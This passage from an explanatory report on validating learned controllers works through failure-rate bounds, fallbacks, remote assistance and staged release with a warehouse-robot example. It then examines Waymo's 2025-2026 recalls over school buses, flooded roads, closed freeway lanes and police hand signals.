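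The assumption that crashes resemble near misses is especially doubtful for learned controllers. If a dirty scanner prevents the warehouse robot from detecting a person, the robot calculates no time to collision and does not brake. Its log shows an uneventful run until contact. The operator cannot estimate how often this happens from near misses with people the fleet did detect, however many it records. The operator needs an independent camera above the aisle to count the people that the robots failed to detect.

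## Deciding whether and where to deploy

Before approving a learned controller, someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable and compare the evidence with that limit. One limit is rarely enough, because some failures are much worse than others. Suppose the warehouse operator accepts at most 10 failures of any kind per 100,000 runs, or two a day across the fleet of 100 robots. For slides towards a person, it accepts at most 1 in 10 million runs, or about one every 500 days.

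### An acceptance table

The testers have completed 20,000 ordinary runs without a failure. They have also wetted the floor for another 200 runs, and the robot slid in 40 of them.

| Item | Evidence so far | Failures per 100,000 runs | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary running | no failures in 20,000 runs | at most 15 | 10 | not yet shown |
| Wet floor | 40 slides in 200 staged runs; wet on 1 run in 2,000 | about 10 | part of the 10 | uses up the whole limit |
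| Slide towards a person | no tests; someone is in the aisle on half of wet runs | about 5 | 0.01 | far too high |
| Unfamiliar situations after a change | no tests | unknown | 2 of the 10 | not yet shown |

The robot is not ready. At these rates, one of the fleet's robots would slide towards a person about once a day.

The last row covers situations that nobody has listed. Sixty types occurred only once in the log, so the operator expects about 300 in every 100,000 runs to involve a new type. The bound of 15 already allows for these, because every type in the log was new when the robot first encountered it. It doesn't allow for situations caused by changes, such as a new season or new packaging, so the operator reserves 2 of the 10 failures for them. If changes add another 300 unfamiliar runs per 100,000, the robot may fail in at most 1 in 150 of those. To show this at 95% confidence, testers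 need about 450 independent situations that the developers did not prepare for, and the robot must handle each one or stop safely.

The operator should also list the assumptions behind these figures, with the evidence for each and the consequence if it is wrong:

| Assumption | Evidence | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is wet on 1 run in 2,000 | three years of maintenance logs | at 1 run in 400, wet floors cause 50 failures per 100,000 runs |
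| The runs are independent | 20,000 runs spread over 100 days | if each day counts as one observation, up to 3% of days could still be bad ones |
| A hosed floor is as slippery as a leak | friction measured at three leaks | the 20% failure rate does not apply |
| The operator will run the version that the testers tested | software version records | the count of ordinary runs starts again |

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, such as an untreated hazard or insufficient test coverage. Assessors can find defeaters by building a counter-case, in which they try to refute the claim.

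### Excluding a condition or adding a fallback

An operator who finds a gap can collect more data, exclude the condition, add a fallback or release the system in stages. Additional ordinary runs would lower the bound of 15, but they wouldn't help with wet floors, where the testers already know the failure rate is too high. Developers can retrain the robot for wet floors, or the operator can keep it off them.

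Exclusion works only if the system detects the excluded condition. Suppose the operator fits a sensor that halts the robot before it reaches a wet floor, but the sensor misses 10% of wet floors. The robot still slides on one in five of those, so the remaining failure rate is

1/2,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/100,000.

This is a tenth of the original rate.

The 10% is itself a test result. If the sensor missed 30 wet floors out of 300, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 13%. The upper bound on the robot's wet-floor failure rate is about 25%, so together they allow up to 1.7 failures per 100,000 runs. The operator can set aside 2 failures for wet floors and 2 for unfamiliar situations, which leaves 6 for everything else. The robot then needs

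3/0.00006 = 50,000

ordinary runs without a failure. The existing 20,000 count towards this if the sensor does nothing except halt the robot. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in the total must divide the 5% chance of error among the four bounds involved, which raises the requirement to about 73,000 runs.

The calculation also assumes that the floors the sensor misses are no more slippery than the rest. If it mostly misses thin films of water on which the robot slides 60% of the time, the remaining rate is 3 in 100,000. Testers should therefore run the robot on the floors that the sensor missed. Checking the sensor in service is harder because the robot has no independent way to check whether a floor was wet. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, this lack of ground truth limits monitoring during operation. However, a person with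 a moisture meter could check a sample of the warehouse's aisles.

Even with the sensor, a robot would slide towards a person about once every ten days, which is 50 times the limit. To meet the limit by detection alone, the sensor could miss no more than 1 wet floor in 500. A lower speed may be better. At 1.5 metres per second instead of 2, the robot needs 0.57 metres to stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2. In the slide recorded earlier, it began braking 0.60 metres before its line, so it would have stopped in time at the lower speed. Lowering the speed works even if nobody detects the water. But driving takes a third longer, and testers must check that the controller doesn't start braking later at this speed.

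Authorities might exclude road vehicles from an area at short notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a proposed US bill under which a federal notice could order driverless vehicles to avoid an emergency area for up to 72 hours. The vehicles would have two minutes to comply. They would not have to recognise the emergency themselves, but they would be unprotected until somebody issued the notice.

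A fallback must also be safe where the system uses it. Stopping is the obvious choice for a warehouse robot, but not if the robot would block a fire door. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes a letter of 8 July 2026 in which the US road safety agency, NHTSA, told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Testers should therefore check both whether and where a system stops.

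### Help from a remote person

Many driverless car services use remote assistants for situations that the software cannot resolve. According to Koopman, four conditions have to hold for this help to work:

1. The car must know when to ask. This is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
2. The assistant must understand the situation. A live view may not be enough. For example, the assistant may need to review earlier video to find out whether the car struck a pedestrian who is lying on the ground or the person simply tripped.
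3. The assistant must have enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a scene can take tens of seconds or longer, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
4. The assistant's mistakes must be rare enough, because the car may be unable to correct them. If the car asks about the colour of a traffic light and the assistant gets it wrong, the car may drive through a red light. Assistants therefore need training, qualification and monitoring.

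Small losses at each step add up. Suppose the warehouse robot asks for help in 90% of the cases where it needs it. The assistant understands the situation in 95% of those cases, has enough time and control in 90% of the remainder, and then gives the right instruction 98% of the time. Help works in

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 75%

of the cases. An operator who checked only the instructions would report 98%.

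Remote help is also too slow to prevent a slide. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels 20 metres while an assistant spends ten seconds studying the scene. The robot has to reach a safe state by itself. The assistant can then decide what it should do next.

#### When many machines need help at once

Suppose each of 100 robots needs help twice a day, for three minutes each time. This makes ten hours of work a day, which one assistant on duty around the clock could handle. If a power cut leaves all 100 robots waiting at once, the assistant needs five hours to help them all. Clearing the queue in 15 minutes would take 20 assistants.

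Koopman warns companies to prepare for surges in requests for remote help, including those from hurricanes and earthquakes that they have not yet experienced. The operator therefore has to plan staffing for the largest plausible number of simultaneous requests. It could reduce the staff needed by ensuring that robots can wait safely for hours or restart in groups. An earthquake may also cut the assistants' network connection, so the robots would need a fallback that works without remote help.

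### Releasing the system in stages

Understanding Robots notes that people want to know a driverless service is safe before it operates on a large scale, but the best evidence comes only from operating at that scale. Even tens of millions of miles on a private track would provide little evidence, because public roads are much less predictable.

Companies therefore begin with restrictions. In San Francisco, the public can take a driverless Zoox from one storefront to about a dozen chosen destinations. Tesla serves a much larger part of the Bay Area, but with a safety driver behind the wheel. In Austin, Tesla removed safety drivers gradually, starting with a handful of cars in January 2026. It had about 25 driverless cars in Texas by April and at least 158 some months later.

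The 3/n bound for n runs without a failure also shows how much risk each expansion can add. If the next stage has m runs, the evidence does not rule out an average of

3m/n

failures during that stage. This is 3 failures if the next stage is as long as all the previous running, and 30 if it is ten times as long. An operator who cannot accept 30 failures therefore needs to expand more slowly or find other evidence.

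Expanding slowly also gives the operator time to react. The warehouse robot still needs 30,000 ordinary runs to reach 50,000, and ten robots can complete them in 15 days. Suppose an undiscovered fault causes one failure in 1,000 runs, and the operator takes a day to notice it and stop the robots. Ten robots would fail about twice in that day, while the whole fleet would fail about 20 times. *Science of Safe AI* similarly points out that one bad driver does less harm than a whole fleet of cars that makes the same unsafe decision.

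Staged release doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, and a smaller fleet takes longer to complete them. Staged release also provides no evidence about conditions that don't occur during a stage. For example, the 15-day trial might fall entirely in dry weather. Before each stage, the operator should decide how many runs it needs, which conditions it must include, and which failures would end it.

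The US government is trying a form of staged release with Zoox. NHTSA announced on 30 July 2026 that Zoox may commercially deploy up to 2,500 of its robotaxis a year for two years (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The agency can issue operational authorisations that expand as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), though Zoox still needs permission from individual states.

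If the first 2,500 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 91 million miles a year. At the human death rate RAND used, that distance would involve about one death, or about ten if the cars were ten times as dangerous. The cap limits the harm they could do in a year, but they would need three years without a death to reach RAND's 275 million miles.

### Which evidence survives a software update

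An update to the controller invalidates different evidence from a move to another site:

| Evidence | New controller, same building | Same controller, new building |
|---|---|---|
| How often the floor is wet | valid if the routes stay the same | measure again |
| Failure rate on wet floors | test again | valid if floor, speed and load are similar |
| Sensor's miss rate | valid if the sensor, its software and the robot's speed stay the same | check on the new surface |
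| Bound from ordinary runs | start again, or justify counting some earlier runs | start again |
| Recorded failures | reuse as tests | reuse as tests, and look for new hazards |

Updating the controller usually invalidates results that depend on its decisions, but not facts about the building. This is a good reason to keep the software that halts the robot on wet floors separate from the learned controller, because developers can then retrain the controller without retesting the sensor from scratch.

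Frequent updates can prevent evidence from accumulating. Ten robots make 14,000 runs a week, so a supplier who retrains the controller every week will never reach 50,000 runs on one version. The supplier can update less often, use a larger fleet, or show that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated that even a small doubt about that last claim would require cars to drive millions more miles.

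Bloomfield and colleagues recommend analysing the likely effects of a change to decide which tests to repeat, and testing more widely if those effects are hard to specify. The operator can then install the new version on a few machines first. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that keeping the old version may be more dangerous if it has a critical flaw. The assessor therefore has to compare the risks of updating with those of waiting.

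### What standards and regulators ask for

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving, and existing standards apply mainly to equipment. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) summarises brake rules that NHTSA proposed in June 2026 for cars without a brake pedal. These cars would have to stop within the same distance as other cars. The agency treats whether the software brakes when it should as a separate question. Under such a rule, the warehouse robot's brakes could pass even though the robot brakes too late on wet floors.

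#### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. For object detection, *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* (UL Solutions) explains that the developer has to argue credibly that the sensors will detect and classify relevant objects within the operational design domain (ODD).

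The standard includes lists of topics for developers to consider. According to its scope statement, reproduced by ANSI, the American standards institute, these lists are not exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add whatever is relevant to their own ODD. A developer therefore can't ignore a rare case just because it is not on a list. The statement also describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

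UL 4600 does not define an acceptable level of risk or any pass/fail criteria for safety, according to its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement. Two developers could therefore both follow the standard while accepting very different failure rates. The warehouse robot's operator would still have to choose the limit of 10 failures per 100,000 runs.

A buyer should also ask for more than a statement of conformity, including the results for each condition and the assumptions behind them. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a set of unofficial answers from 2021 by a principal contributor to the standard, says that the independent assessor may work for the developer. The assessment report states how far the developer has met the requirements but does not reveal the contents of the safety case.

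If a supplier cites ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's specification on artificial intelligence and safety in road vehicles, the buyer still needs to know which conditions the data include, how the supplier measured coverage, and which failures it kept out of training.

#### The planned US performance standards

According to its entry in the federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated cars and assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. The tests should address areas where the software would be the sole driver. NHTSA also plans to choose measures that predict and track the safety outcomes associated with each competency.

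The entry doesn't mention data coverage or rare cases, whereas EASA asks for performance tests covering all pairs of ODD parameters. The plan is still at an early stage, and the agenda listed a notice seeking public comment for October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (19 November 2026) lists a proposal on vehicle lighting and a December workshop on automated driving, but not this notice.

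In *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Stillman that officials aim to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards. If the consortium started when NHTSA announced it, its work would continue until about July 2029, several months after that target.

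Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. This is reasonable for a legal requirement, but it makes rare cases harder to test, because developers could train the car for the exact construction-zone layout that NHTSA publishes. The agency could instead publish the permitted range of layouts, lighting and traffic, then choose the exact combination on the day of the test. Manufacturers could test their cars across that range beforehand, but they could no longer be certain of passing.

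Other tests could use situations the car is not expected to handle by itself. An opinion article in Streetsblog proposes that manufacturers demonstrate how a car recognises such a situation, what safe action it takes by default, and how an authorised person can intervene. Regulators would also need to know what remote assistants may do and how the company records their actions. NHTSA could run these tests under conditions it reveals only on the day, much as the warehouse operator tests whether the robot handles an unfamiliar situation or stops safely.

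## Waymo in 2025 and 2026: the situations that many safe miles missed

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026, according to Understanding Robots. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses, driving into floodwater and entering closed freeway lanes. Such a recall is a software update or a new limit on where the cars may drive. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so no customer has to take a car to a garage.

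### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own comparisons with human drivers strongly favour its cars. In December 2025 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* later reported 13 times fewer pedestrian crashes, based on data Waymo had collected over 170 million miles. Both figures are reductions of about 92%. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites a company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes of all kinds than human drivers.

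The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. The falling rate shows that Waymo is improving, but not how its cars compare with human drivers.

None of these figures includes violations that end without a crash. A car that drives past a stopped school bus fails any reasonable safety requirement, even if it hits nobody. Investigators need other records to find such failures, such as police citations, video from cameras on the buses and the company's own monitoring.

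### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and then drove round the front of it, near students who were getting off, and down its other side. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Its investigators judged that there had probably been other cases, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

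NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, when the car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classed it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

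Waymo had therefore foreseen the condition, and in the cases it describes, the car had already stopped or was stopping for the bus. The fault was in prediction and planning, so more pictures of school buses might not have prevented it.

Earlier mileage could not have revealed the fault either, because the faulty release did not yet exist when Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later linked to it happened on 22 September, roughly two million miles later at the fleet's usual rate. Waymo found that event through its own monitoring.

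#### The first repair

On 30 October Waymo decided to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule. The new software passed the company's validation, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last dated 14 November.

The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made software changes. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet. A missing update is less likely to explain a violation on 1 December, reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, because the rollout had ended two weeks earlier.

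The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request and said it believed the updated cars already performed better than human drivers around buses.

Waymo and the district also recorded buses together, covering "various light patterns and conditions", according to a company statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Such recordings can improve recognition of the signals, but they would do little to fix the fault described in the recall filing, where the car had recognised the need to stop and then gave priority to moving. The recordings make sense if some of the later violations began with poor recognition, but Waymo didn't identify any such violations in its statement.

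#### The remote assistant's answer

A later failure in Austin involved a human remote assistant. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the Waymo car did, and one passed after it.

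The question shows that Waymo had foreseen this exact situation. The car also stopped without help. But it accepted a wrong answer that it could not correct, a risk of remote assistance that Koopman describes. Better training data might have removed the need to ask, but checking the assistants' answers against recorded bus encounters would address the error more directly.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a further safeguard, a separate onboard system that checks every planned path against traffic laws and physical limits. Such a system could enforce a rule against passing an extended stop arm, whatever an assistant answers. The NTSB's account doesn't establish whether the car in Austin had this safeguard, what the assistant could see, or why the car needed assistance. The board has not yet determined the probable cause and is also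 investigating other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

#### Whether the repair worked

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that most of the incidents came after the remedy date. If NHTSA counted the 12 earlier citations, at least 13 incidents came after the remedy.

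Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The later incidents may have ended by March, which would be consistent with Waymo's reply.

The 12 citations in the recall filing fell within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, the roughly 20 weeks of school between April and early November would have brought about 34 citations. With none, the 95% upper bound on the new rate is 3/34 of the old rate, or less than a tenth. That would be good evidence of a large improvement if the cars met as many buses per week after March as they did in those seven weeks, and if violations were as likely to be caught.

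In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that figure, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the violations.

#### Koopman's criticism

Koopman doubts Waymo's explanation. In many of the videos, he writes, the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, so a fault that makes a waiting car start moving cannot explain those cases. If he is right, the recall addressed only part of the problem. He also suggests that a change to end-to-end machine learning, where one model handles everything from sensor input to driving, may have caused the failures, but he calls this speculation.

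Koopman's comparison with human drivers is weaker. Austin had counted 24 violations by a Waymo fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars. It had issued more than 7,000 violations in all, in an area with about 700,000 residents, which he treats as a rate of roughly 1%. But a robotaxi may work all day and meet far more school buses than a private car does. If it meets 12 times as many, the two rates per bus encountered are about equal.

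Koopman also quotes an Austin police official who said that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, and he takes this as a sign that people learn from a fine. But if only about 1% of drivers receive a citation in a semester, nearly all of those cited once would avoid a second one by chance. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers also lacks the rates needed to judge it. The recall filing mentions that the company's safety board reviewed human rates of passing school buses, but gives neither those rates nor Waymo's own.

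Whatever these comparisons show, Koopman wants Waymo to place stopped school buses outside its operational design domain (ODD) until it has proved that a fix works, and to avoid bus routes and stops when buses are due. School districts publish the stops with estimated times, and Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. An exclusion based on a timetable is more dependable than one based on the car's sensors because it works even if the car fails to recognise the bus. Waymo would have to offer less service in the mornings and afternoons.

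### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, after severe weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down but kept going. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo had foreseen floods to some extent, because its software could flag such water, but the software didn't then decide to stop the car. Waymo left the cause entry on the form blank, so it is unclear from the filing whether the software misjudged the depth, treated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger, or failed in some other way. Waymo could therefore have fully met a data requirement that covered only recordings of flooded roads without preventing the failure.

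The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022. If the behaviour was present from the start, the fleet drove for four years before the one event the filing describes.

Waymo first restricted the service. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions did not require better driving software, and Waymo could apply them to every car within hours. NHTSA accepted them as an interim measure and required an amended report describing the final remedy.

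The interim restrictions from April were too narrow to keep all cars out of flood water. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restrictions applied to faster roads, and CBS News doesn't give the speed limits on the flooded streets, so the cars may have got past the restrictions or driven on streets the restrictions never covered.

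### Closed freeway lanes

According to CBS News, Waymo's robotaxis did not use freeways until November 2025, when they started in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Their earlier mileage is therefore little help in judging how they respond to freeway closures.

The first failures in the recall occurred in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognize and respond to closures.

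On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Waymo says that in the May events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. More examples of signs and cones may improve recognition. The second fault concerns how the software weighs one danger against another, so a test needs to present both dangers together. Waymo's filing doesn't break down the seven cases by explanation.

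The 13 events also happened on only three days. Several cars may have encountered the same closure, in which case the events provide less information than 13 separate failures would. The filing doesn't give the locations precisely enough to tell.

#### The June repair and the November recurrence

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down if it might be inside one. Waymo also took steps to identify planned closures and to let remote assistants do more when a car entered one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

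The recall documents cited by Rivers list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The first of these happened about 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. A repair can therefore seem successful for months, particularly if nobody counts how many closures the cars encountered in that time.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, and one that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective actions. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, but kept testing on freeways with specialists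 behind the wheel.

Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes on 19 November, and Rivers reports that it covered 4,488 vehicles. The company attributed the problem to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson described the recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology as it expands to more complex places.

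### Police hand signals

A second recall filed the same day, also reported to cover 4,488 vehicles, concerned officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions but was in a collision after something blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May 2026 and adds that the officer had signalled the car to stop. Once the car could no longer see the officer and the junction looked clear, it moved off and hit a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction.

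Waymo had foreseen hand signals, and according to this account the car correctly interpreted the one it received. It then acted as if the instruction no longer applied. A collection of photographs or short clips of officers could include every gesture and still miss this failure, because the failure depends on what happens after the gesture. Waymo completed an update on 6 November. None of the reports describes a recurrence, but they appeared within a few weeks of the update.

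### Tests aimed at these failures

The failures call for different tests:

| Situation | Did the car detect it? | What went wrong | A test aimed at the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus, as described in the recall | yes | the car moved off too early | require the car to wait until the signals end, with other traffic present, and repeat after each update |
| School bus on 12 January | it stopped and asked | the assistant answered wrongly and the car complied | send assistants recorded encounters and give the car some wrong answers |
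| Flooded road | yes | the car slowed but did not stop | approach impassable water at the speed limit |
| Closed lanes in April and May | not always | poor recognition, wrong priorities, or both | combine signs and cones with another hazard |
| Officer's hand signal | yes, at first | the car moved off after losing sight of the officer | hide the officer after the signal to stop |

Waymo tests rare situations in simulation. In its August article, the company describes simulated traffic that reacts to the car, and an AI "critic" that looks for bad driving in simulation and in millions of road miles each week. These tools did not prevent the closed-lane incidents that autumn. They may have prevented many other failures, but recall documents would not show this.

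### What the average leaves out

The recalls are consistent with Waymo's crash comparisons, because failures in a few rare conditions barely change an average over 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, parents in Austin would have good reason to want them kept away from school buses.

Koopman says a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent driver in any specific situation. Where a car falls short, he asks for restrictions in those situations, not for the whole service to end. California similarly closed the freeways to Waymo but let it carry passengers on other streets. Requiring a car to meet the standard in every situation before it could drive anywhere could keep it off the road even if it prevented many injuries overall.

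He also calls the school-bus incidents a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. That goes too far if the argument is only that the cars injure fewer people per mile. The criticism is much fairer when applied to how Waymo validates repairs. The bus software passed validation, but violations continued, and cars drove into freeway closures again after two rounds of changes meant to prevent this. Testing the repairs on failures held back from the developers might have exposed some of these weaknesses earlier.

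The DMV will lift its order only when Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Additional miles of ordinary freeway driving would add little to that evidence. By the same calculation as for the wet floors, Waymo's cars would need to encounter 299 independent closures without wrongly entering any to show that they wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 100.
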